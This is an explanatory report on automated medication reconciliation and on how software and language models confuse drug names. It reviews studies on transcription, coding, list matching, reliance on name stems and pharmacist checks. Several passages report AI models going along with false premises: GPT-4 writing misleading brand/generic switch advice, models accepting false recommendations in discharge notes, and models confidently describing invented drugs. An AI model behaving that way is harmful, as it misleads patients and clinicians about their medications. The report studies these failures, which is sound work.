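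Language models can now read notes well enough to make this check plausible. *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models* (Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with 20 published rules for identifying a lung disease that some cancer drugs cause. All 309 patients had cancer and a code for the disease in their records, and two lung specialists decided who really had it. The models gave a better trade-off than the rules between avoiding false cases and finding enough cases to study. This is good evidence that a model can check a recorded diagnosis, but the study did not test whether a model can work out why a patient takes each of a dozen drugs.

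*Performance of large language models in prescription review* (2026) tested this more directly by having five models look for errors in prescriptions. On average, the models detected 41% of cases where the drug did not fit the diagnosis, compared with 63% of duplicate drugs. ChatGPT detected 20% of the diagnosis mismatches and Qwen 17%, while the other three models averaged about 57%, so a hospital cannot assume that a good result for one model applies to another.

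No one seems to have published a test of a language model that infers indications from notes to catch name confusion. Such a test would need to guard against circular reasoning. If a model reads "hydralazine" on the medication list and infers that the patient has high blood pressure, the drug and the indication will always match. The test should require the model to find the reason for the drug somewhere other than its name, such as in a description of symptoms or the patient's own account, and to report when the notes give no reason. Even then, the check could miss an error, because a clinician who trusted the wrong name may already have written "high blood pressure" in the notes.

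## Reading medication lists and matching them by machine

To automate reconciliation, software has to gather a patient's records, extract each drug with its dose, route and frequency, convert each name to a standard code, match the entries on two lists, and report the differences. Any of these steps can expose a name-confusion error, hide it, or create a new one.

Research has concentrated on the early steps. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 studies that used machine learning for some part of reconciliation. All dealt with building the medication history, mostly by extracting drugs from clinical notes (67 studies) or images (21). Only two also compared lists to find discrepancies, and none tried to resolve them.

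In one of those two studies, a program extracted drugs from clinical notes and labelled whether each one matched the discharge prescriptions. The other tested a web application that retrieved a patient's medication list, let the patient confirm or add drugs, and flagged the differences. It was the only usability study of the 94, and the rest developed models on existing data.

Automated comparison is more common than these counts suggest, because the reviewers excluded purely rule-based tools. An earlier review they cite found that about half of electronic reconciliation tools detect discrepancies automatically. Their search also ended in June 2024 and would have missed any commercial system without a published evaluation.

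### Gathering the sources

Collecting records from several places can expose a name error because the records may disagree. *Reconciling Records* (Singh, Sittig and Layden, 2010) describes a man who took terazosin for an enlarged prostate. He told emergency staff that he took a medicine starting with T to make him urinate, and they entered torsemide, a powerful diuretic. At discharge, the hospital listed torsemide as a home medicine and told him to resume it. His usual clinic discovered the mistake when he asked for a refill, because its record listed terazosin.

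Software that could read the clinic's record at admission would have found the conflict immediately. Checking the drug against its purpose might not have helped, because the man's description fits torsemide at least as well as terazosin.

Extra sources are useful only if they are independent. By the time the man left hospital, torsemide could have been in the emergency note, the admission list and the discharge summary, all because of one entry. A program that counted these as three sources would assign more confidence to the wrong drug, so it needs to track where each entry came from.

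### Extracting drugs from speech and images

Developers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, roughly the share of words the software gets wrong. Behling (2026) points out in *MedWER* that a transcript can be 95% correct and still swap one drug for another. Behling's alternative measure counts only errors in terms from a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury.

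A measure of this kind still weights all substitutions equally. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) gives the example of amoxicillin transcribed as ampicillin, which counts as one ordinary error even though the two antibiotics have different uses. The same study found higher error rates for speakers with non-American accents, especially Nigerian ones.

Background noise can cause a transcript to include a drug that nobody mentioned. In an example from *Beyond WER* (2026), a patient describes a dull ache in the ankle. When noise is added to the recording, the transcript also includes "I take Metformin", and a language model can then copy the drug into the clinical note. Because the name is spelt correctly, a reader would suspect an error only if the drug conflicted with another source or the patient did not have diabetes.

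Handwriting causes similar trouble. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) describes a phone app that reads prescriptions in rural Bangladesh. The app accepted "Napa", a brand of paracetamol, as a morphine product and showed three false morphine warnings. It accepted wrong matches for 2 of the 89 test lines. About 26% of the written names were not in its dictionary, and the app left those for a person to check.

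For uncertain matches, the app suggested a name and asked the user to confirm it. The user rejected 18 of 28 suggestions but accepted "Relaxo (dantrolene)", a muscle relaxant, for a line that read "Rolac 25", a brand of the painkiller ketorolac. Asking for confirmation catches most wrong guesses, but the suggestion can influence what the user reads.

Photographs of pills might avoid confusion between drug names, because they show what the patient actually has. Tabja Bortesi and colleagues found 13 studies of pill images, 10 of which used pictures of a single pill. None reported using photographs taken by patients.

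### Extracting drugs from text

*A conversational artificial intelligence agent for medication reconciliation and review* describes AMREC, one of the systems that appeared after the review's search. AMREC uses a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model released in July 2024, to extract 18 elements from each prescription. A voice agent then goes through the resulting list with the patient, corrects it, and asks about any other medicines. In user testing, the agent could confirm, correct, remove and add drugs.

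The model extracted 98.3% of the elements correctly, which sounds better than it is for a whole list. A patient with 10 drugs has 180 elements:

- Expected mistakes: 180 × 0.017 ≈ 3.1
- Chance of a flawless list, if mistakes are independent: 0.983^180 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6%

Mistakes are probably not independent, since one unusual or badly written prescription is likely to cause several. More than 4.6% of lists would then be flawless, but the average would still be about three mistakes per patient.

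The 98.3% figure also doesn't measure how often the drug's name is wrong. The share of wrong names could range from zero, if none of the mistakes were in names, to about 31% (18 × 1.7%), if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely, but a hospital would need a separate figure for names.

Talking with the patient could correct some of these mistakes. But the Pennsylvania patient who took temazepam was unsure whether she took Valium, so she might not have objected if an agent had read out "diazepam". Asking what she took each pill for would have given her a better chance of noticing the mistake.

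Other systems read the directions that come with a prescription. According to Healthcare IT News' *AI improves medication management and aids caregivers at Emory Healthcare*, the Emory hospitals in Atlanta use AI to convert free-text directions from pharmacies into fields in the patient's record and to infer missing details. This saves typing but could hide a wrong drug. An unusual dose or frequency is a clue that the drug name is wrong, and software that fills a gap with the usual value for the named drug removes that clue.

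### How the format of the record affects the model

Even when a record is already in electronic form, its layout can affect how well a language model reads it. Hospitals often exchange records in a standard format called FHIR, which stores each prescription as a block of nested labels and codes. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, gave five freely available models the prescription histories of 200 synthetic patients and asked them to list the drugs each patient was currently taking. Each history came in four formats, for 4,000 runs in all:

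- **Raw data:** the nested FHIR blocks, with administrative fields removed.
- **Table:** one row per prescription, in date order.
- **Narrative:** one sentence per drug, with current drugs first under their own heading.
- **Timeline:** one line per prescription in date order, with current and past drugs mixed.

The scores below combine the share of current drugs that the model listed with the share of listed drugs that were right. A perfect score is 1. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The number in each model's name is its size in billions, except for Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

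| Model | Raw data | Table | Narrative | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.636 | 0.683 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.915 | 0.859 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.874 |

The narrative worked best for the three smaller models that could do the task, and raw data worked best for the largest. BioMistral, which had extra training on medical papers, produced mostly garbled text. The narrative had an advantage because a program had already separated current drugs from past ones, so the model only had to copy the current ones.

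Switching from narrative to raw data made little difference for the largest model. With the narrative, it listed every drug correctly for 197 of the 200 patients, and the scoring program could not read its output for the other three. With raw data, it listed every drug correctly for 196.

The model's low score on the timeline is also partly an artefact of the scoring program, which accepted only exact matches. Most of the drugs the model appeared to invent were real ones to which it had added a code number, and the program counted each of these as both a missing drug and an invented one. Pator instead suggests that the model had trouble reasoning about time.

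The models omitted drugs more often than they invented them. Pator states that this held for all 20 combinations of model and format, but the results show it in 15. In the other five, the two measures were equal, and in four of those BioMistral scored zero. Small models had particular trouble with long lists. Mistral-7B found 96% of the drugs for patients taking one drug, but only 24% for patients taking eleven. The largest model remained nearly perfect on lists of up to 16 drugs.

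All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so the limits of the small ones are weak evidence about today's best models. Those limits are more relevant to a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers.

An omission can hide a name swap. If software leaves temazepam off the home list, an order for diazepam looks like a new drug the hospital chose to start. The study doesn't show how often a model replaces one drug with another, because its scoring would count a swap as one omitted drug and one invented drug.

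### Giving each drug a standard code

Two lists can use different names for the same drug, so software usually converts names to codes before comparing them. American systems often use RxNorm, a catalogue of drug names from the US National Library of Medicine. The library's *RxNorm Overview* explains that RxNorm groups names with the same meaning into a concept and gives each concept a number. For example, "NAPROXEN 250MG TAB,UD" and "naproxen@250 mg@ORAL@TABLET" both belong to concept 198013, a 250 mg naproxen tablet. RxNorm also links each product to its ingredient and brand names.

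These links can expose confusion between a brand name and a generic name. Klonopin is linked to the ingredient clonazepam, so a program can detect that Klonopin and clonidine are different drugs. The links also prevent false alarms when one list has Altace and the other has ramipril, because both names are linked to the same ingredient.

RxNorm covers drugs available in the United States and leaves out dietary supplements. A foreign brand may therefore have no code or get the code of an American product with the same name. For example, a traveller's Dilacor could be coded as diltiazem even though the tablets contain digoxin.

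A code also makes a wrong name look more reliable. Once the nurse had entered "tiazepam" as diazepam, any program would have found a valid code for diazepam, and every later system would have received that code without the original spelling.

Language models make a different kind of mistake when they supply codes from memory. In *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (2025), a model without access to a drug catalogue got none of 48 medication codes right. Five of the codes did not exist, and the other 43 belonged to something else. Those 43 are more dangerous because a program that only checks whether a code exists would accept them. When the model could look terms up, it retrieved all 48.

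### Correcting a misspelt name

Many entries don't match any catalogue name exactly. NLM offers a free service that finds the closest entries in RxNorm, and the National Library of Medicine has described how a 2015 version worked:

1. It broke the entry into words, expanded abbreviations and removed the names of salts. "METOPROLOL SUCCINATE 200MG TAB" became "200 metoprolol mg tablet".
2. It looked for a known ingredient or brand name among the words.
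3. If it found none, it separated letters from numbers, as in "Atripla600", and completed shortened names, such as "hydrochlorot" for hydrochlorothiazide. It did not complete a name that could be short for several drugs.
4. If a word of five or more letters was still unknown, it substituted the closest drug name by edit distance, such as Viagra for "Viagro".
5. It collected all entries containing that drug and ranked them by the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in the two entries. "Viagra 100 mg blue pill" and "Viagra 100 mg oral tablet" share three of seven, for a score of 3/7, or 0.43.

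Step 1 can remove an important difference between drugs. It reduces both metoprolol succinate and metoprolol tartrate to "metoprolol", although only the succinate releases the drug slowly.

Step 4 is the most likely to create a name-confusion error. Given "tiazepam 15 mg", it would probably select diazepam over temazepam, and step 5 would then search only diazepam products. The strength is the best clue in the entry, because temazepam comes in 15 mg capsules while diazepam tablets come in 2, 5 and 10 mg, but at that point it could affect only the order of the diazepam products. A program that compared name and strength together would be more likely to find the right drug.

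In *An Approximate Matching Method for Clinical Drug Names*, Peters, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2011) tested the original version on three sets of names that simpler matching had failed to find. Spelling correction helped in only 42 of the 480 cases where the program used it. Many of the unknown words were not drug names. For example, the program changed "capsul", meaning capsule, to "capsin". Other unknown words were brand names missing from RxNorm, and the program often replaced them with a different brand.

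Overall, when the program found the right entry, it ranked that entry first in 68% to 85% of cases. In the other cases, some of the first choices were the right drug in another form. Peters and colleagues intended the program to help human experts, who would decide whether a match was valid.

The 2015 version at least returned a comment when it changed a search term, such as replacing "aspirn" with "aspirin". The National Library of Medicine's *API Changes 202107* (2021) announced a new search engine and the end of these comments. The service now returns a ranked list of candidates with scores, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *getApproximateMatch* page, a score is meaningful only relative to others from the same search. A hospital therefore can't set one cutoff score above which every match is safe.

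A program that uses the service should therefore keep the original spelling and refer uncertain matches to a person. This might add little work. In Staab and Karnopp's *Mapping Medication Orders to RxNorm Concepts*, more than 95% of one health system's orders received a code, and only about 10% of the codes came solely from matching similar text.

Lists of known alternative names can also reduce guessing. In *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History*, Jiang, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared a program that used a hand-built list with general methods that chose the most similar name. On clinic notes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the program gave the expected label to 93.6% of drug mentions, compared with 86.3% for the general methods. The true advantage may be smaller, because the researchers used some of the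 same vocabulary to build both the program and the reference answers.

### Lining up two lists

Once both lists have codes, a program pairs the entries that match and reports the rest as differences. The result depends on what it counts as a match:

| Home list | Hospital order | Same text? | Same ingredient? | Same drug class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altace | Ramipril | No | Yes | Yes |
| Klonopin | Clonidine | No | No | No |
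| Temazepam | Diazepam | No | No | Yes |
| Glipizide | Glyburide | No | No | Yes |

Matching by text raises a false alarm on the first pair, and matching by class misses the errors in the last two. Matching by ingredient gets all four right if both names are correct and have the right codes, but it reports a swap as two separate differences.

Some programs tolerate small spelling differences when they compare lists, which is risky for drug names that people confuse. Hydralazine and hydroxyzine have an edit distance of 3, so a program that allowed three edits would treat them as the same drug and report no difference.

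Jiang and colleagues compared 27,552 drug mentions in clinic notes with the medication history stored elsewhere in the same patients' records, and found that the match rate depended heavily on the matching rule. Only 16.7% of mentions exactly matched a drug recorded for the same visit. The figure rose to 90.2% when they also accepted matches by ingredient or broad category and included drugs recorded up to 30 days before or after the visit. Many of the added matches were by category alone, so they may have linked different drugs.

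Strict matching has the opposite problem. Researchers examined 100 mismatches under a stricter rule based on standard codes, and 80 arose because the program had failed to map the name in the note. Only 7 looked like drugs that appeared in the note alone. If a hospital reported every such mismatch, pharmacists would spend most of their review time on software errors.

### Reporting the differences

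The last step is to present the differences in a form that a clinician can check, and some recent systems use language models for this. Corti's *Reconcile every medication list* describes a commercial agent that compares lists line by line and sorts the drugs into Continue, Start, Stop, Change or Needs Clarification. Its instructions forbid adding drugs that are not in the source lists and require it to trace every discrepancy to its sources. When the intention is unclear, the agent should ask for clarification instead of making a "best guess". Corti gives no figures for how well the agent follows these rules.

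The same instructions bar the agent from inferring what a drug is for. This keeps it from inventing a diagnosis to fit a wrong drug name, but also from detecting that a patient who describes a sleeping pill has an order for a daytime sedative.

*Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) describes another system that looks for conflicts between a patient's information and the medical record. The system gives its language model a summary that lists each condition and drug with its code, so the model can cite the exact entry behind a discrepancy. A clinician can then find the entry quickly, but the entry itself may contain the wrong name.

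Software that compares lists could also help measure how often swaps occur. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) provides medication lists extracted from the discharge summaries of about 300,000 hospital admissions. Researchers can compare these lists with the drugs prescribed in hospital.

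## How language models themselves confuse drug names

A language model that checks medication lists can also confuse drug names, partly because related drugs share stems that make them sound alike. A model can learn that drugs ending in -cillin are antibiotics and answer questions about any of them without having learned much about the particular drug. It may then be poor at catching mix-ups between drugs such as nicardipine and nifedipine, which are confused largely because they share a stem.

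### Invented drugs with real stems

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with made-up drugs in *What's in a Name?*. They took real names from the AMA's list of stems, kept the stem (the part that marks the drug's class, such as -cillin), and replaced the rest with a meaningless beginning, so ampicillin became "dimicillin". For comparison, they also replaced the stem, which gave "dimiglimto". Mo and colleagues call -cillin the affix and the rest of the name the stem, but this report uses "stem" in its usual drug-naming sense.

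Ten models did two tasks. In the multiple-choice task, they chose what a drug was from four options: the definition that fits the stem, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the open task, they answered questions a patient might ask, such as whether dimicillin is effective for a bacterial infection. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each answer treated the drug as real, and agreed with human reviewers in 92% of 300 cases.

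On both tasks, the models generally accepted names like dimicillin more often than names like dimiglimto. In the open task, the small model Olmo 3 accepted 39% of the invented drugs with real stems as real, and Qwen2.5 accepted 36%. Meditron3, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra medical training, accepted 71%, as well as many of the wholly meaningless names. On the multiple-choice task, three larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and two versions of Google's Gemini, wrongly picked the definition that fits the stem more often than the small models did.

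A pharmacist might also guess that dimicillin is an antibiotic, and the guess would probably be right if a company launched a drug with that name. The mistake is presenting the guess as fact. The open task is the fairer test because a model could answer "probably an antibiotic, but not a drug I can identify", which was not an option in the multiple-choice task.

When Gemini 3 Flash accepted an invented drug whose name contained a real stem, it expressed uncertainty in only 1.8% of answers, compared with 5.0% for real drugs. Olmo 3 hedged much more often, but at about the same rate for invented drugs (27%) and real ones (28%). A pharmacist can therefore learn almost nothing about whether a drug exists from how cautiously an answer is worded.

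Mo and colleagues also attached drug-name stems to everyday words, and models still described "tablecillin" as a medicine. When told to reason before answering, the models accepted fewer invented drugs but rejected more real ones. A hospital that used this instruction would miss fewer errors but get more false alarms.

It is unclear how consistent the effect is. Mo and colleagues tested each stem with ten beginnings on two small models. They write in the main text that few stems produced the same result reliably, but in an appendix they describe reliable results as widespread. In both places, they report that the effect was strongest for drugs that block a particular protein, such as the cancer drugs that block EGFR.

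### Separating the stem from the whole name

A model that answers correctly about ampicillin may have learned about ampicillin itself or only about names ending in -cillin. To tell these apart, Mo and colleagues compared the probability that a model gave to the right answer for four versions of each name. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Name | Beginning | Stem | Probability of the right answer |
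|---|---|---|---|
| Ampicillin | Real | Real | 0.90 |
| Dimicillin | Invented | Real | 0.70 |
| Ampiglimto | Real | Invented | 0.20 |
| Dimiglimto | Invented | Invented | 0.10 |

The difference between the real name and the meaningless one is 0.80. Three scores divide it up:

- **Stem score:** (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.75. This is the effect of the stem alone.
- **Beginning score:** (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.125. This is the effect of the beginning alone.
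- **Whole-name score:** (0.90 − 0.70 − 0.20 + 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.125. This is the effect that appears only when both parts are real.

The scores add up to 1, and in this example the model relies mostly on the stem. Mo and colleagues averaged each score over ten sets of invented parts. They classed a drug by its highest score if that score was at least 0.1 above the next highest. They classed a drug as having no signal if the difference between the real and meaningless names was not reliably above 0.1.

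The scores cover 653 real drugs on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. The remaining drugs in each row either depended on the beginning or had no clearly highest score.

| Model and task | Whole name | Stem | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, multiple choice | 18% | 18% | 59% |
| Olmo 3, open | 26% | 12% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5, multiple choice | 24% | 32% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5, open | 29% | 17% | 40% |
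| Meditron3, multiple choice | 23% | 31% | 37% |
| Meditron3, open | 15% | 6% | 73% |

The models relied on the stem more in the multiple-choice task, where knowing the drug's class was enough. Relying on it did little harm there. Olmo 3 chose the right definition for 74% of stem-driven drugs and 76% of whole-name drugs, but only 21% of drugs with no signal.

*When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026), from Ai2, which develops Olmo 3, describes the no-signal drugs as ones the model showed no real sign of knowing. That is a little too strong, because a drug also falls in this group if the difference is large on average but varies a lot between the ten sets. Meditron3's 73% has another explanation, which is that the model accepted nearly every name in the open task, so real names could not stand out.

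Many drugs on the AMA's list are also obscure. Of the 653 names, 37 never appeared in Olmo 3's training text and another 21 appeared fewer than ten times. The drugs on a typical patient's home list are probably better known, so the model would probably do better on them.

### Antazoline and naphazoline

Olmo 3 confused antazoline with naphazoline when asked whether antazoline works for allergic conjunctivitis, which makes the eyes red and itchy. Antazoline is an antihistamine, so it is a reasonable treatment. The model instead described it as a drug that narrows blood vessels, as naphazoline does, and said people with high blood pressure should generally avoid it. The two names have an edit distance of 3, the same as hydralazine and hydroxyzine, so a person could easily confuse them too.

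Antazoline had a stem score of 2.27. A score above 1 means that invented names ending in -azoline got a higher probability than antazoline itself. This may reflect a flaw in the open-task scores, which use the probability of a "yes" to the patient's question to estimate whether the model treats the drug as real. A model can recognise a drug and still answer "no" because it is wrong about what the drug treats.

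In another example, Olmo 3 credited seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, with trial results that belonged to other drugs ending in -ciclib. The model correctly described minocycline and zolpidem, which had high whole-name scores. Mo and colleagues chose these four cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often such errors occur.

Models may rely on the stem more when a drug is rare. Olmo 3's training text is public, so Mo and colleagues could count how often each name appeared in it. In the multiple-choice task, rarer drugs had higher stem scores, though the correlation was weak (−0.21). In the open task, the correlation was −0.06, which could easily be chance. Ai2 reports the link without mentioning this difference. If the link is real, it is a problem for a name check, because an order for the rarer drug of a confusable pair is more likely to be a mistake.

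Models seldom mentioned the stem when they explained their answers. Mo and colleagues asked the three models to explain their choices for 70 stem-driven drugs. The models chose the right definition 172 times, and only 7 of those explanations mentioned the stem. When the same drugs' names had invented beginnings, 22 of 109 explanations mentioned it, 12 of them from Olmo 3. A pharmacist therefore usually cannot tell from a model's explanation whether the answer rests on anything more than the end of the name.

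### Where the shortcut sits inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a set of numbers to the next. Mo and colleagues copied some of these numbers from a run with a real stem into a run with a meaningless name, to see which ones changed the answer. In roughly layers 2 to 10 of Olmo 3's 32 layers, copying the numbers at the end of the drug name had a strong effect on the answer. In later layers the effect was even stronger, but it came from the numbers at the end of the whole prompt, just before the model answers.

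The researchers then adjusted the numbers in layer 8. This switched the model's answer to "non-existent drug" for 84% of the invented drugs it had most strongly accepted. The opposite adjustment made it accept 76% of those it had most strongly rejected. A developer could perhaps use this to make a model more careful, but the experiment used only names with invented beginnings, so the effect on real drugs is unknown. A hospital that rents a commercial model usually can't adjust its internal numbers.

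The same restriction limits the main findings, because the scores require access to a model's probabilities and Mo and colleagues could calculate them only for small open models. The wider test included commercial models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, but these were smaller, faster versions, not their makers' best. The study is strong evidence that the shortcut exists, but it shows little about how often the best models of late 2026 use it. It also covers only names built on the AMA's stems, although *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that models rely too much on names when they identify the ingredients of Chinese medicines.

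### Words that are not drugs

Language models can mistake a made-up word for a drug even when it lacks a drug-name stem. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can pick out fabricated medications. Mo and colleagues cite it as showing that models mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs. Presumably, appearing in a medication list made the names look like drugs. Misread handwriting can also put a meaningless word in such a list.

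Researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York inserted fictional medical terms into descriptions of patients. MedCity News (2025) reports that popular chatbots accepted the terms and elaborated on them with detailed false information.

Mo and colleagues examined 70 answers that treated an invented drug as real and found that 79% contained facts about an existing drug. Commonly, the model had mistaken the invented name for a brand name or other name of that drug. A model that reads "tiazepam" on a patient's list could therefore describe diazepam, or write diazepam on the new list, without mentioning that the original entry matched no drug.

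The other 21% of the answers contained nothing that reviewers could trace to a real drug. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* found that several models also made up drug names and doses in answer to obscure questions on the Chinese pharmacist licensing exam. In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which forms various drugs come in, and it invented an average of 1.14 forms per drug. A drug's form can help reveal a wrong name, as when eye drops are listed for a drug that comes only as tablets, but a model that invents forms can miss the mismatch.

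### False statements in discharge notes

Reconciliation software often reads discharge notes, which can contain errors. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* describes a later study from Mount Sinai that tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. Doctors had added one false recommendation, such as drinking cold milk to treat bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, to each of a set of real discharge notes. When asked to identify any false information, the models accepted the added advice in 46.1% of cases, compared with only 8.9% for health myths from Reddit.

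Dennstädt attributes the difference to the professional style of the notes. That may be part of the reason, but the two sources also contained different claims. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that one of the myths was about rectal garlic, which is easier to recognise as false than advice about milk. A fairer test would put the same claim in both sources.

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worst, accepting more than 45% of the false statements on average. Those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%, and GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. Newer models may well do better.

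Models accepted the statement more often when the prompt included a claim that a senior clinician had confirmed it. Medication records contain many such assurances, and a note that a pharmacist has verified an entry could make a model less likely to flag it as a possible error.

A wrong drug name is probably harder to detect than the false advice in this study. Cold milk is bad advice for anyone with a bleeding oesophagus, but "hydralazine 25 mg" is an ordinary entry that is wrong only if the patient takes hydroxyzine instead.

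### Brand and generic names

Early evidence that models had trouble with brand names came from RABBITS, a 2024 benchmark. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues swapped brand and generic names in medical exam questions without changing the correct answers. The models' scores fell by between 1% and 10%. One likely reason is that the models had partly memorised many of the original questions from their training text, so the drop is weak evidence that they did not know which names belonged together.

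Models of that period could match brand and generic names almost perfectly when asked directly, but they did not always use this information. In *Wait, but Tylenol is Acetaminophen…*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2024) told five models that a drug had new side effects and asked for a note advising people to take the same drug under its other name. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote the note every time.

The models did much better when the prompt told them to recall the brand and generic names first and said they could refuse an illogical request. With both additions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the right reason in 94% of cases. A reconciliation prompt could likewise require the model to write the generic name beside each entry before comparing two lists.

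Matching medication lists by ingredient only helps if the generic names are right, and newer models still get many wrong. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark 1.2 and Claude Opus 5 on Indian outpatient prescriptions. The models had to supply each drug's generic name, which was not printed on the sheet. Each model produced 446 to 600 fabrications about medicines in about 600 runs, or 0.7 to 1.0 per run. Most were wrong generic names for drugs that were on the prescription, and a program that matches lists by ingredient would pass these errors on. Indian brands are probably less common in training text than American ones, so the rate may be lower elsewhere.

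Newer models also strongly favour particular products. *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), a release from Japan's science and technology agency, JST, describes about 880,000 drug recommendations by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Several products were available for each combination of disease and active ingredient, yet on average a single product was the first choice in 97.5% of cases. The models tended to favour original brands over generics. The study tested recommendations, but a model with the same tendency might replace a generic name with a familiar brand when it rewrites a medication list. The ingredient would still be right, but the new name could be one that people confuse with a different drug. For example, clonazepam could become Klonopin, which people confuse with clonidine.

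### Misheard names

Misspellings arise from similar sounds and from typing slips such as hitting a neighbouring key, according to *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*. These errors often produce a word that is not a drug name, like "tiazepam", which an alert reader can spot. Dictation software and tools that record a patient's visit are more likely to turn a misheard name into the correctly spelt name of a different drug, so there is no misspelling to alert the reader.

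A language model that reads the transcript may not detect that the software has written ampicillin for amoxicillin. Both drugs are antibiotics and both names end in -cillin, so a model that relies on the stem will miss the error. It is more likely to detect a mix-up between cetirizine and sertraline, which sound alike but have different stems and uses, if the conversation includes the reason for taking the drug.

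### How the errors compare with people's

People also make some of these errors. They use stems to guess what a drug does, and they mistake rare names for common ones. They also correct names without comment, as the Pennsylvania nurse did after reading "tiazepam" as diazepam and entering it that way.

People often confuse names that begin alike, which also sit close together on hospital menus. The models that Mo and colleagues scored relied mainly on the beginning of the name for at most 60 of the 653 drugs. A model might therefore be fairly good at noticing when someone clicks metformin instead of metronidazole, but worse at noticing when someone confuses two drugs of the same class. This is only a guess, because Mo and colleagues did not test the models on documented mix-ups in realistic medication lists.

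Another difference is that copies of a model tend to repeat one another's mistakes. Two nurses reading the same scribbled entry may well read it differently, and their disagreement would prompt someone to check. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time, as those in the JST study did, would make the same wrong correction for every patient with that entry, and asking it twice would add little protection. But a hospital that discovers a repeated mistake can write a rule to stop it, which is harder to do for a tired nurse's slips.

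### Looking the name up

In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, calls for built-in safeguards that check medical claims before a system presents them as fact. For drug names, the obvious safeguard is to make the model consult a database. This can make a large difference, as it did for the model that gave correct medication codes only when it could search a catalogue.

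Lookup also corrects a model's errors about a drug's effects. In *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, GPT-4o without a reference database rated phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, as a rare cause of liver damage. With access to the database, it correctly rated phenytoin as a well-known cause, the highest rating.

The model still has to search for the right name. *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model to Enhance Annotation* describes a tool in which a language model picks out the drug name from a user's question and searches FDA labels for it. The tool identified 2,037 of 2,141 brand names (95%). For 189 of these, it searched under a different name, such as risedronate sodium for Atelvia. Those substitutions were correct, but a wrong one would retrieve accurate information about the wrong drug. The software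 should search for the exact entry first and display any substitution it makes.

A model can also misread its sources. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, misread research and gave a dangerously high dose for a drug.

Even a perfect lookup only establishes that a drug exists and what it is. It would reject dimicillin and "tiazepam", but name-confusion errors usually replace one real drug with another, and the lookup would accept diazepam entered in place of temazepam. To catch that error, the software has to compare the retrieved facts with the rest of the entry, such as the 15 mg strength that pointed to temazepam.

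## What pharmacists check, and what AI adds to it

Several people, mostly pharmacists or pharmacy technicians, check each drug's name between a patient's home list and the first dose in hospital. Each one compares the name with other evidence, such as a pill bottle, a diagnosis or the code on a package. This can reveal a name-confusion error only if that evidence still points to the right drug.

### The checks in order

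| Step | What the checker compares | A mix-up it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| History taking | The patient's account, pill bottles and outside records | Torsemide recorded for terazosin |
| Order verification | The order and the patient's conditions, test results and other drugs | Irbesartan 150 mg recorded as atenolol 150 mg, an unusually high dose |
| Filling | The order or label and the products on the shelf | A neighbouring product with a similar name |
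| Product verification | The filled product and the order | Midodrine sent for minoxidil |
| Barcode scan | The code on the package and the order | Midodrine sent for minoxidil |
| Counselling | The drug's purpose and what the patient expects | Hydralazine for a man with an itchy rash |

A pharmacist or technician who takes the history can check sources outside the hospital's records, and these may be the only ones with the right drug name. Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI can make health system pharmacy faster, safer, smarter* (2026) describes a case involving a relative of Alan Portnoy, a pharmacist at a drug-database company. Her doctor had stopped some of her drugs, but the hospital that admitted her could not see this in its records and restarted them. Portnoy noticed and had the mistake corrected, but the drugs were back on her list when she moved to a rehabilitation unit.

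In order verification, a pharmacist reviews the order before anyone fills it, usually at a screen and without meeting the patient. An odd dose stands out, but a wrong drug at a normal dose may not, especially if the patient has many conditions, because the drug could easily suit one of them. DHInsights reports on a study of pharmacists' medication reviews at McLean, a psychiatric hospital, where patients had an average of 8.4 medical problems and took an average of 9.2 medicines before admission.

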